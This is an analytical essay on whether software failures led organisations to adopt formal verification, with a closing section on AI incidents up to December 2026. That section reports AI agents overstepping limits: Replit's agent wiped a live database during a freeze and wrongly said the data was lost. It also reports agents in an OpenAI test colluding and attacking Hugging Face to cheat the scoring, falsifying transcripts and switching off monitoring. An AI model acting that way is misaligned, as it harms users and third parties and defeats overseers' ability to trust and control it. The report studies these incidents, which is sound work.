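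Formal methods also made some services faster. Engineers modelled how the Aurora database commits a change and found a safe way to cut the messages involved from two network round trips to one and a half. They also rewrote code for RSA, a widely used encryption method, so that it handled up to 94% more operations in the same time on one of Amazon's processors, and proved the new version correct. Improvements like these save money every day, and those savings are easier to show to a manager than the benefit of preventing an outage. Brooker and Desai, who work for AWS, don't say how much the proofs cost, but the company has kept paying for them.

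AWS still has outages. One common kind begins when a brief slowdown makes customers' programs retry their requests, and the extra requests then keep the system overloaded. No single step is wrong, so checking the usual rules doesn't reveal the problem, and AWS relies on simulation instead. In October 2025, a more ordinary bug made DynamoDB unreachable in one region and disrupted many well-known websites. Two automatic processes had interfered with each other while updating the service's network addresses. A model checker can find this kind of error if somebody models that part of the system.

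AWS also benefited from earlier work at other companies. Engineers at the computer makers DEC and Compaq had used TLA+ on processor designs, which helped convince Newcombe's group. The RSA proofs used HOL Light, the theorem prover that John Harrison wrote and had used for his proofs at Intel. Intel's proof work had helped HOL Light mature, so AWS could use it without first having a failure like Intel's division bug.

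## Which features of a failure went with lasting investment

Amazon took up formal methods without pointing to a public failure, and CrowdStrike announced no proof in response to a failure that cost its customers billions. So a failure is neither necessary nor sufficient for adoption, but the kind of failure may still matter. The table compares the cases on cost, attributability and irrecoverability, the three features set out at the start. Failures since 2017 are too recent for the ten-year test, so for these the last column gives what is known so far.

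| Case | Cost, and who bore it | Traced to a fault and a party? | Loss undone? | Product repairable? | Lasting proof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SACEM trials, 1980s | Very little; RATP and supplier | Yes, within the project | No real loss | Yes | Yes |
| Therac-25, 1985–87 | Six overdoses; patients | Two faults, after long denial; AECL | No | Yes | No, apart from isolated projects |
| Clapham, 1988 | 35 deaths; passengers | Loose wire; the railway | No | Yes | No |
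| Pentium, 1994 | $475 million; Intel | Yes; Intel | Little actual harm | No | Yes |
| Ariane 5, 1996 | $370–500 million; mostly governments | Fault yes, responsibility shared | No | Yes | Yes at Airbus and EDF, probably for launchers |
| Wenzhou, 2011 | 40 deaths; passengers | Yes; designers and managers | No | Yes | None documented |
| Heartbleed, 2014 | Unknown; websites and users | Yes; a small, poorly funded team | No | Yes | Yes, mostly in other projects |
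| The DAO, 2016 | About $60 million; investors | Yes; the fund's programmers | Yes, by a fork | No | Yes, but optional |
| Parity, 2017 | $150 million; wallet owners | Yes; Parity | No | No | None known |
| Cambrian line, 2017 | No injuries | Yes; supplier | No real loss | Yes | None known |
| 737 MAX, 2018–19 | 346 deaths, over $18 billion; passengers and Boeing | Yes; Boeing | No | Yes | None announced |
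| La Milesse, 2019 | No serious harm | Fault yes, several checkers missed it | No real loss | Yes | Recommended only |
| Euler, 2023 | $197 million; depositors | Yes; Euler | Yes, returned | Yes | Used on the second version |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | $5.4 billion; mostly customers | Yes; CrowdStrike | No | Yes | None announced |
| Balancer, 2025 | About $128 million; depositors | Yes; Balancer | Partly | Not the older pools | Some proof before and after |
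| Amazon, since 2011 | No public failure cited | – | – | – | Yes |

Investment in proof lasted in six of the nine cases that are old enough to judge. That count includes Ariane 5, Heartbleed and the DAO, where organisations that had not made the mistake did much of the lasting work.

### Testing the three features

Total cost explains little. Lasting proof followed SACEM's faults, which cost almost nothing, while Boeing has announced none after crashes that cost it billions.

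The cost to whoever decides whether to invest matches lasting investment better, since Intel paid for its own recall, while CrowdStrike's customers bore most of the cost of its outage. But Boeing put its own costs at nearly forty times Intel's charge, and its remedy was a second sensor rather than formal methods. Ethereum is also an exception, because investors stood to lose the money and other people paid for most of the proofs.

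Attributability can't explain much either, because engineers found the exact fault in almost every case, including Clapham and CrowdStrike, which did not lead to proof. Finding the fault may still be necessary, since no unexplained failure in these cases led to proof. Having a single culprit seems to matter less, since responsibility for Ariane 5 was spread over several partners and the explosion still led to new tools.

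Irrecoverable losses show the opposite of the expected pattern. Of the eight failures old enough to judge, three killed people, and those same three were the only ones that did not lead to lasting use of proof. If deaths made no difference, a split this clean would occur by chance once in 56 times. It would be stronger evidence if someone had predicted it, but anyone who tries enough features on eight hand-picked cases will find one that divides them neatly. The entry for Wenzhou is also uncertain, because ter Beek and colleagues concentrate on European work published in English and could easily have missed Chinese projects.

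Still, the pattern has a plausible explanation. After a fatal accident, investigators usually find several causes and need to make the system safe soon. An interlock, a second sensor or a new wiring test often deals with more of those causes than a proof about one program would.

The prospect of an irrecoverable loss may matter more than the experience of one, as it did for Newcombe at Amazon.

Of the three features, an unrepairable product is the one most closely linked to lasting investment, but the evidence is only two cases. Intel could not patch the Pentium, and nobody could edit The DAO. Amazon, RATP and the makers of Ariane are exceptions because they could all correct their software. Parity is an exception in the other direction, since it could not correct its contract and there is no sign that the loss changed how anyone used proof. Intel also could not repair its faulty 386 chips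 and kept selling them, though a proof about the logic of the design would not have covered their fault.

### Four rival explanations

Perhaps what matters is less the failure than the situation of the people who had to respond to it. Each of these explanations also has exceptions:

| Explanation | Present, but no lasting proof so far | Lasting proof without it |
|---|---|---|
| A method was ready | CrowdStrike, 737 MAX | RATP, which paid for the tools |
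| The requirement could be stated exactly | CrowdStrike, La Milesse | No clear case |
| One buyer or maker could impose proof | AECL, Boeing, CrowdStrike | Ethereum |
| Proof had found faults that tests missed | Most of the medical device industry | Airbus |

Methods take a long time to mature. In a 1985 study by Redwine and Riddle, cited in Pfleeger (1998), software technologies including formal verification took 11 to 23 years, with a mean of 17. Abstract interpretation was almost twenty years old when Ariane 5 exploded, so a company could soon sell it. The Therac-25 accidents came too early, since even in the 1990s the staff of the Seattle machine could not find a tool that could check their main safety rule.

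But a determined customer can pay for what is missing, as RATP did. In a study of twelve industrial projects from the early 1990s, Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston concluded that tool support had so far been neither necessary nor sufficient for success (described in Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues, 2009, *Verification and Formal Methods*).

Of these features, an exact requirement comes closest to being necessary for lasting investment. For *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025) interviewed 30 people who prove that programs meet their specifications, and analysed 29 of the interviews. Eleven of the 29 said that such proving works only when the requirements are well defined. Intel had exact requirements in a standard for arithmetic, cryptographers had them in published definitions, and an overflow is an error in any program. Balancer is the closest to an exception.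 It paid for proofs although nobody had yet stated the property that mattered most, and the proofs, though correct, did not protect the money.

The power to impose proof helps explain why its use spread so unevenly. Hitachi's signalling business used proof for RATP but not at La Milesse. Military customers had similar power. A chronology in *Shelves of Technical Books*, a reader's notes on the history of computing, lists an interim British defence standard that required proof for the most safety-critical systems in 1991, three years before the Pentium bug. Barroca and McDermid (1992) wrote in *Formal Methods* that the main examples of program verification outside universities came from the American security community. AECL, Boeing and CrowdStrike also had the power to impose proof, because they controlled their own software, and could have ordered proofs the day after their failures, but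 they saw no sufficient reason to do so.

Faults that tests missed gave RATP and Amazon such a reason. Twelve of the 29 people in the study by Brugger and colleagues described finding errors in code or specifications as a success of verification. But proof can find errors only after somebody tries it, so these finds explain why organisations keep using proof better than they explain why organisations start. At Intel, the recall helped secure funding for the first proofs, and the bugs that later proofs exposed gave managers a reason to keep funding the work. Good results do not always spread, however, as the Seattle machine shows.

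All four conditions held by the time proof became routine at RATP, Intel and Amazon. As far as outsiders can tell, CrowdStrike met only the first three. It also bore little of the loss from its failure, which may be the more important difference.

### When proof pays

A simple rule brings most of these findings together. Let *p* be the yearly chance of a serious failure, *L* the loss that the deciding organisation would bear, *r* the share of that risk that proof would remove, and *C* the yearly cost of the proof. Proof pays when

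*p* × *L* × *r* > *C*

Intel took a $475 million charge for the Pentium, and engineers later spent twenty person-years verifying the calculating part of the Core i7. The other figures here are assumptions: a person-year costs $300,000, the project takes three years, and proof removes 80% of the risk. The project would cost $6 million, or $2 million a year. If the chance of such a failure in a given year is *p*, proof avoids an expected annual loss of *p* × $475 million × 0.8, or *p* × $380 million. Proof therefore saves money if *p* is above 1 in 190.

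The answer depends heavily on the other terms:

| Situation | *L* | *r* | *C* | Proof pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel's actual charge | $475 million | 0.8 | $2 million | 1 in 190 |
| Loss of only $10 million | $10 million | 0.8 | $2 million | 1 in 4 |
| Proof covers little of the risk | $475 million | 0.1 | $2 million | 1 in 24 |
| Proof replaces most of the tests | $475 million | 0.8 | $0.2 million | 1 in 1,900 |

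Gwennap, an informed outsider, estimated early on that the Pentium replacements would cost at most $10 million. If a failure cost that much, proof would have been worth buying only if Intel expected a failure at least every four years. Managers learned from the recall that an error could cost them nearly fifty times that estimate, although the recall did not make proofs cheaper or design errors more common.

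A failure can also correct a bad estimate of *p*. AECL's safety analysis had put the chance that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion. If that had been the chance per year, a proof that removed 80% of the risk of a loss as large as Intel's would have been worth about $1.50 a year. RATP learned about *p* and *r* from faults in trials, at much lower cost.

In this rule, a feature of a failure matters only if it affects one of the terms. A product that can't be repaired raises *L* because the maker has to replace it. A clearly responsible party is more likely to have to pay. If the exact fault is known, engineers can judge whether proof would have caught it and so guess at *r*. The rule leaves out the total cost to society, which is why CrowdStrike could respond modestly to such an expensive outage.

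Companies tend to try cheaper remedies first, and these can leave too little risk for a proof to be worth its cost. Suppose the yearly chance of a Pentium-sized loss is 1 in 50. Proof would then be worth $7.6 million a year, well above its cost of $2 million. If a simple check already removes nine-tenths of the risk, the proof is worth only $760,000 a year, which is less than it costs. Boeing's second sensor and CrowdStrike's staged releases probably reduced the value of proof in this way, though nobody outside the companies has the figures.

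Savings on testing make proof easier to justify. The last row of the table assumes that proof replaces tests costing $1.8 million a year, which reduces the extra cost to $200,000. Proof replaced tests in roughly this way on the Core i7. If proof costs less than the tests it replaces, it saves money even when *p* is zero, so a company can have reason to adopt it without a disaster. The prospect of replacing tests seems to have been a large part of its appeal at Airbus.

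The rule counts deaths only as far as the decider pays for them or chooses to care about them, so a regulator using the same *p* could reasonably reach a different answer. It also needs numbers that few organisations have. Richards, in *Formal Methods at Scale*, argues that the benefit of a new design technology must be clearly measurable before anyone can make a business decision to adopt it. According to Woodcock and colleagues, one criticism in the study of twelve projects was that formal methods had no generally accepted cost model. Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2018), in *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*, still described strong evidence of their usefulness as "scarce and largely anecdotal". A recall does give the company one of the numbers the rule needs, because its cost appears in the accounts.

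### What disasters do to attention

Political scientists have studied a similar question about governments. They use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, rare and harmful event that can push a problem up the political agenda. Thomas Birkland's 1997 book finds that greater damage and more news coverage go with more attention to the problems a disaster reveals, according to the summary of his work in Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland*. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* notes that such an event can open a "window of opportunity" for change, but that not every event does.

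While a failure has people's attention, the remedy they adopt depends on which solutions are already available. Intel could draw on its research on model checking, and AECL on the interlocks of the Therac-20.

Birkland proposed in a 2006 book that governments learn from disasters as experience from earlier ones accumulates. Several of the cases fit this better than the idea of a single decisive shock. Intel had a second arithmetic bug in 1997, Heartbleed was one of a series of attacks on secure connections, and the FDA had years of recall records as well as the Therac-25 accidents.

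People can also learn too narrow a lesson. Birkland argued in 2008 that the United States' new focus on terrorism after the September 11 attacks took attention away from natural disasters and weakened its response to Hurricane Katrina. Birkland (2009) asks whether policy makers drew the "correct" lessons from the two events. Intel's response to the division bug was far more successful, but it did nothing to prevent Spectre and Meltdown.

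This research is about elections, agencies and laws, so it applies better to regulators than to companies. A company can change its methods without public attention, as Amazon did.

### How methods spread, and what stops them

In *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), a history of computer-checked proof, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie considered the main social influence on the field to be the need to predict how computers would behave when lives or security depended on them. He also described the role of powerful organisations such as the US National Security Agency. This suggests that people often pay for proof because they fear a harm, rather than because they have suffered one. That fear didn't make proof common, however. Clayton, in *Tale of leaky data, bugs and spooks*, read the book as explaining why program verification had promised so much and delivered so little.

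In a late-1990s study for the German information security agency, Robin Bloomfield and Dan Craigen examined the adoption of formal methods. Adelard, the British consultancy that did the study, says in its *Reports* that formal methods have a long history but no substantial adoption among software engineers at large. Bloomfield and Craigen suggested using models of how new technologies spread. In these models, a few enthusiasts accept rough tools and a lot of extra work, while most organisations wait until a method is easy to use and has succeeded at organisations like their own.

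According to Woodcock and colleagues' summary of the study, formal methods had made real progress in critical fields, but some successes had taken "heroic" effort, tools often failed to spread from one research group to another, and advocates had promised too much. This helps to explain why a success such as the one in Seattle can fail to spread. It also fits the cases where proof spread furthest with the least persuasion, overflow analysis and equivalence checking. Ordinary engineers could run both without learning to write proofs, so they had to change very little about how they worked.

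In *Reality Check on Formal Methods in Industry*, Chiari, Camilli and colleagues (2025) contrast chip design, which adopted formal methods early, with software, where they were long confined mostly to fields such as railways and aerospace. They attribute the use in those fields to the exceptionally severe consequences of failure. Medical devices don't fit that explanation well, because their failures also kill people, yet their makers have seldom used proof. The seven practitioners they interviewed, from companies including ASML and Philips, found that one commercial tool fitted into their existing work. However, all seven already used the tool, and one of the researchers works for its vendor.

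Surveys of why others hold back from formal methods mostly find obstacles related to *C*, the cost of proof. Gleirscher and Marmsoler surveyed 216 practitioners and researchers, who saw formal methods as useful but hard to use, with skills, education and the size of real systems as the main difficulties. In the 2020 survey of 130 experts, 71.5% chose engineers' lack of training as an obstacle, and only 26.9% chose high cost with no immediately visible benefit. *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase (Experience report)* (2026) also reports a lack of training, along with incomplete documentation and tools that use different terms for the same thing.

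Brugger and colleagues put an unfavourable balance of costs and benefits first among their barriers, and one of their interviewees called verification "ridiculously expensive". Scarce expertise is a large part of the expense, so this conflicts less with the 2020 survey than it seems to. Nineteen of the 29 interviewees said that verification demands a lot of expertise. Twelve mentioned the work of keeping proofs up to date as code changes, which makes proof an ongoing expense.

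Of the 29 interviewees, 22 named how critical the software is as a key test of whether verification is worthwhile. The study's four success factors are a focus on the most critical parts, an early start, mature tools and an easy fit with existing work, and don't include a past disaster. However, most of the interviewees worked in universities or the public sector, and more than half had helped to develop the tools they used. They could explain what makes a proof project succeed, but a manager who had turned one down might have given different reasons, perhaps including whether there had been a recall.

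### Few cases, mostly famous

Nine cases are old enough to judge, but three features and four rival explanations, each either present or absent, can combine in 128 ways, so many different accounts would fit the cases equally well. The explanations also overlap. Intel had a large loss, an unrepairable product, an exact requirement and experts within reach, and we cannot separate their effects using the record. Barroca and McDermid noted in 1992 that isolating what makes a project succeed is always difficult, and more cases of the same kind would not remove that difficulty.

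The choice of cases adds to the problem. SRI International's *Illustrative Risks to the Public* is a large catalogue of computer failures in fields including space, defence, aviation, railways, power, medicine and finance. The famous failures are a tiny, non-random selection from a list like that. *Software Horror Stories*, a web page that links to a university course on verification, includes the Therac-25. Such selections probably make proof look like a more common response to failure than it is.

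Deliberate studies of formal methods have a similar problem. Woodcock and colleagues collected data on 54 industrial projects and called their sample "highly biased". All 54 had used formal methods, so the sample could not include projects that considered proof and rejected it.

Many of the claims that a failure led to the adoption of formal methods also come from people who favour proof, and some are only implied. A slide on processor verification in Schürmann's *Logosphere* lists Intel's theorem prover and, directly below it, a Pentium bug that cost 500 million dollars. A reader would naturally conclude that Intel adopted the prover because of the bug. That is partly true, and the dates are known well enough to tell which part. For most of the other companies on such lists, nobody has published the dates.

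## AI incidents up to December 2026 measured by the same features

The dates of AI failures are easy to find because nearly all the well-known ones have happened since 2023 and journalists reported them within days. None is old enough for the ten-year test, but we can compare them with the older cases on cost, attributability and irrecoverability, and look at the remedies people chose.

### A robotaxi that moved again

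On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired an engineering consultancy, Exponent, which could work from the vehicle's recordings. The software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car began to pull over when it should have stayed where it was. In November Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles and changed how they responded to such collisions. It estimated that without the change, a similar accident could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

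Cruise fixed the software within weeks, but the business never recovered. California suspended its driverless permits three weeks after the accident, partly because, according to the regulator, Cruise had not disclosed the dragging. The chief executive resigned and about a quarter of the staff lost their jobs. Cruise reportedly paid the woman at least $8 million and later paid about $2.1 million in penalties, mostly for incomplete or false reports. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi service, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. The accident was only part of the reason, as GM also blamed growing competition and the cost of expanding.

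As with the Pentium, the company that made the mistake bore most of the financial loss. The accident gave regulators and rivals a reason to examine testing and reporting more closely, but formal proof was not among the main remedies.

### A database deleted during a freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs with little supervision. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it ran a command that wiped the live database. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

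The session history showed the command, so nobody needed an inquiry to find out what had happened. The agent also wrote there that it had "panicked" and that the data could not be restored. It was wrong about the data, which Lemkin recovered himself. Its explanation that it had panicked isn't good evidence of the cause either, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for an action whether or not that reason contributed to it.

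Replit's chief executive apologised. The company separated development databases from live ones and announced a mode that let the agent discuss changes without making them. Like the interlocks on the Therac-20, the separation helps protect against a bad command whatever its cause. It was also cheap, and the incident caused little lasting loss.

### Chatbots in court

A chatbot on Air Canada's website gave a customer, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about claiming a discount for bereaved travellers. The airline refused him the discount and argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot had written. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered it to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars. The tribunal ruled against the airline because it had not taken reasonable care to make its website accurate, and did not need to know how the chatbot had produced the answer.

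In a much graver case, a fourteen-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot made by Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed, including that the product was defective. The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death. The conversations were on record, but they could not show what would have happened without the chatbot.

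Before the settlement, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. California also passed a law requiring companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. More cases followed against other companies. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that at least eight states had sued OpenAI by November 2026, alleging, among other things, that ChatGPT harmed children and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI replied that it had built in protections for children and would keep improving them.

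### The break-in at Hugging Face

The incident that drew the strongest political response injured nobody. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in an isolated environment. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

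The agents' recorded reasoning suggests that most joined the attack to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Many had an incentive to cheat because their task was impossible. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the way the instructions require.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, and the agents also compromised login details on four other platforms. OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to discover that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI went public on 21 July and later disclosed that agents had also broken into its own systems after the attack.

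Hugging Face and the other services bore the immediate cost, but its size is unclear. They can replace stolen passwords, but they can't be sure of recovering every copy of data the agents obtained.

Failures inside an AI company may stay hidden, whereas Therac-25 patients and Pentium owners could see that something was wrong with the product. *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public* argues that outsiders know about OpenAI's internal failures only because the agents attacked another company. That may overstate it, since METR had already published a report in May on 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions. But a failure confined to OpenAI's testing environment would have had no outside victim to call the FBI.

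The five incidents compare as follows:

| Incident | Cost, and who bore it | Traced to a fault and a party? | Loss undone? | System repairable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 2023 | Serious injury to a pedestrian; GM gave up a $10 billion venture | Yes; Cruise | No | Yes |
| Air Canada, decided 2024 | 812 Canadian dollars; the airline | Party yes, fault not examined | Yes | Yes |
| Character.AI, 2024 | A death; the boy and his family | Disputed, then settled | No | Yes, at least in part |
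| Replit, 2025 | Lost time; one customer | Command yes, reason for it no; Replit | Yes | Yes |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Unclear; Hugging Face and other services | Actions mostly, cause in training no; OpenAI | Only partly | Main model withdrawn |

### From what an agent did to why

To trace a failure of a trained model, investigators have to establish what the system did and then which property of the model made it do that. The records from July were good enough for most of the first step. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of an unreleased research model and about 5% of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale. The investigators read some 1,300 transcripts, which covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board.

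The transcripts were less reliable than a flight recorder or the evidence in the Pentium investigation, because the agents being investigated could tamper with them. More than 7% contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified, although the falsifications METR found were small, obvious experiments. Agents also tried to alter the records afterwards. METR saw no sign that they had changed the transcripts it received, but could not rule it out.

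There were also far too many transcripts for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR warns that these agents made errors, often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts they were reading, and might have misled the investigators on purpose. It noticed no deliberate deception, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed any.

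The second step is much harder. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* divides the causes of such incidents into system features, such as training data; context, such as malicious instructions in something the agent reads; and reasoning errors, such as misunderstanding a request. The impossible tasks are part of the context and help to explain why agents looked for ways to cheat, but not why hundreds of them went on to attack another company even though some recognised that this was outside their task.

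One researcher suggested to METR that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain situations, which could explain why they accepted assignments from one another. To test this, OpenAI could train one version of the model with the collaborative exercises and another without them, then give both the same tasks. If 8% of the first version's runs joined an attack and 1% of the second's did, the exercises would account for most but not all of the problem. Removing them might also make the model worse at legitimate teamwork. The experiment would show only a difference in rates, whereas AECL could identify the instruction that reset the Therac-25's counter to zero.

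According to The Decoder, METR proposed in July that investigators should be able to run experiments like this, search the training data and use every model involved. The August investigation was much narrower. OpenAI had deactivated the main model and restricted researchers' access to it. The investigation did not cover causes in training, and OpenAI removed from the published report some details of how it had trained and used the model, saying they were intellectual property. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that the agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its planned fixes.

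OpenAI published its own account on the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's account is 37 pages long, compared with 91 for the outside investigation. METR had not seen OpenAI's account beforehand and did not check it. METR stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in affected some decisions about wording and redactions.

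On the railways, BEA-TT could trace a wrong speed limit through every check at La Milesse because it is a public body whose job is to investigate such failures. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, say no American agency has both the mandate and the expertise to do the same for AI. They want a federal body that can demand documents and testimony.

Formal methods are hard to apply to a failure that nobody can explain, because it is hard to decide what to prove. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's engineers know which actions to forbid, but at least outside the company, people don't know which properties of the model led to those actions.

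### Who can be made to pay

Courts can hold a company liable without settling that question. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. Boone reports that Bonta calls the company a "public nuisance" in the suit, a legal term for something that harms or endangers the public. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled people about their safety. He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

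OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Both sides may be right, since an industry-wide risk can still be unreasonable for a company to take. The suit also uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it, including an October report that agents inside the company had been able to switch off monitoring. If that succeeds, other companies may disclose less.

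In the rule for when proof pays, *L* is the loss that falls on the organisation deciding whether to verify, and liability raises it. Hugging Face could not have ordered a proof of OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI did not have to count Hugging Face's losses when it planned the test. A court judgment that took a large share of OpenAI's profits would give every laboratory a reason to count such losses. But it would make any method of reducing the risk more valuable, not only proof, and a company would probably start with stronger isolation and monitoring.

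Criminal law fits even less well. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) says that a human who did what the agents did would have committed a felony. But nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and prosecutors cannot charge a model.

### Withdrawing a model

OpenAI could deactivate the research model because it ran on computers OpenAI controlled. Customers use hosted models over the internet without receiving a copy, so a developer can withdraw a model, restrict it or replace it with a retrained version in a day. Intel could not do this with Pentium chips it had already sold. All five systems here could be repaired this way, which gives their makers less reason to get everything right before release.

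It is harder to know whether a retrained model is actually repaired. Suppose that the old version sometimes broke out of its test environment, and the new one has just completed 3,000 test runs without doing so. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 clean runs would be

(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If the tests resemble real use, they give reasonable confidence that the break-out rate is below 1 in 1,000. But a developer that launches 30,000 agents at once could still see almost 30 break-outs from a model that passed. Intel, by contrast, could check every entry when it filled the gaps in its division table.

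Some developers release their models' weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with suitable computers can then run and modify the model. The developer can publish a corrected version, but it can't delete existing copies or make people switch. Released weights resemble The DAO's contract in this respect, but The DAO existed on one shared ledger, whose users could agree to move the money, whereas nobody has a list of everyone who downloaded a model.

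A company that gives away its model's weights probably has less reason to invest in proof than Intel had after the Pentium flaw, because it usually has no customers to compensate. It can't repair the model after release, but that adds little to its own losses unless courts make it pay for later harm.

A hosted model becomes unrecoverable if thieves copy its weights. Anthropic said it postponed training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 so that it could improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment.

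### What people proposed instead of proof

Legislators responded quickly to the break-in. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that in September three state lawmakers called it a warning shot and asked AI companies for an industry-wide safety pact. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and announced plans for a Senate investigation, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. METR says its president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony on 30 September.

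The day before, President Trump and six AI companies had signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026) describes it as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026) sums up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

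The most detailed proposal for binding rules came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies need to slow down enough to proceed safely. He sets out five principles for legislation, most of which resemble something another industry has tried:

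| Amodei's principle | Closest earlier remedy |
|---|---|
| Assess the risks whenever a company begins training a frontier model or starts using one internally, and disclose serious incidents | The FDA's rules on how companies design medical devices |
| Mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, with power to block a model | Independent assessment of railway software |
| Outside evaluators inside each company, with access similar to employees' | RATP's own checks on its suppliers' software |
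| A speed limit on AI that improves AI, perhaps through a waiting period | CrowdStrike's staged releases, loosely |
| A limit on how fast capabilities advance across the industry | None |

Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes a waiting period during which companies would not be allowed to use a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic already waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do such research. Amodei doesn't think voluntary steps are enough, because a single company that ignores them can put the public at risk.

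None of the five principles requires formal proof. They mostly provide evidence about particular models and time to consider it. Testers can at least begin without an exact specification. A risk assessment, like AECL's, is no more reliable than its assumptions. A waiting period helps only if people use it to look for problems and can act on what they find.

The power to block a model could matter more for formal methods than any of the tests. AI has had no customer like RATP, which could refuse a product until its supplier proved something about it. A regulator with blocking power could require such proofs for the parts of an AI system that have exact requirements. The plan doesn't oblige the regulator to do this, and the railway standards suggest that suppliers may not use formal methods when the rules leave the choice of method open.

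It is also uncertain whether Congress will pass such a law. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and have promised to regulate AI, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs interviewed by Stanton, expects the administration to veto any bill they pass. Another interviewee, Shobita Parthasarathy, thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate.

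### Waiting for a Hindenburg

Perhaps these incidents were too small. Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, warned in 2026 that commercial pressure to release products before anyone understands their flaws could lead to a disaster like the *Hindenburg*, the German airship that caught fire in 1937, killing 36 people. His examples include a deadly software update for self-driving cars, an AI-powered attack that grounds airlines worldwide, and the sudden collapse of a major company. He says the airship was "a dead technology" after the *Hindenburg* (quoted in Landymore, *Oxford Researcher Warns That AI Is Heading for a Hindenburg-Style Disaster*).

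Wooldridge's comparison with the *Hindenburg* implies that people would abandon AI rather than start proving it safe. It may also overstate the effect of one fire. Crashes of the British airship R101 in 1930 and the American *Akron* in 1933 had already killed 48 and 73 people, and aeroplanes were becoming a practical alternative on long routes. The closest AI parallel so far, though smaller, is Cruise. Its accident helped to end the company's robotaxi service, while its competitor Waymo kept expanding.

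To trigger the adoption of formal methods, a disaster would also have to be recognisable as an AI failure. In November 2026 the United States had a series of serious outages, including one at Microsoft and a nationwide halt to flights that lasted for hours. Skinner (2026), in *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like*, reports that officials found no evidence that the outages were connected or malicious. Officials traced the flight halt to problems while upgrading old equipment. An AI-powered attack might look much the same at first, and OpenAI took at least a week to recognise its own agents' work in July.

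One investigator of that attack, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The fear is that the next serious incident could be too large to learn from. Nobody can test that forecast in advance, but it is a reason to act on the smaller incident, as RATP did with the faults it found in SACEM's trials.

Others doubt that there will be a single disaster. flyingpenguin's *The Hindenburg of AI Crashes Every Day, and Nobody Cares* accuses Wooldridge of treating harm that is already constant as one future event. If a system cost 50 million people $10 each, the total would exceed the charge Intel took over the Pentium flaw, but few people would complain and none would have much reason to sue alone. If the harm were also spread over years, newspapers would have no single date to report and legislators would have no obvious moment to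 act.

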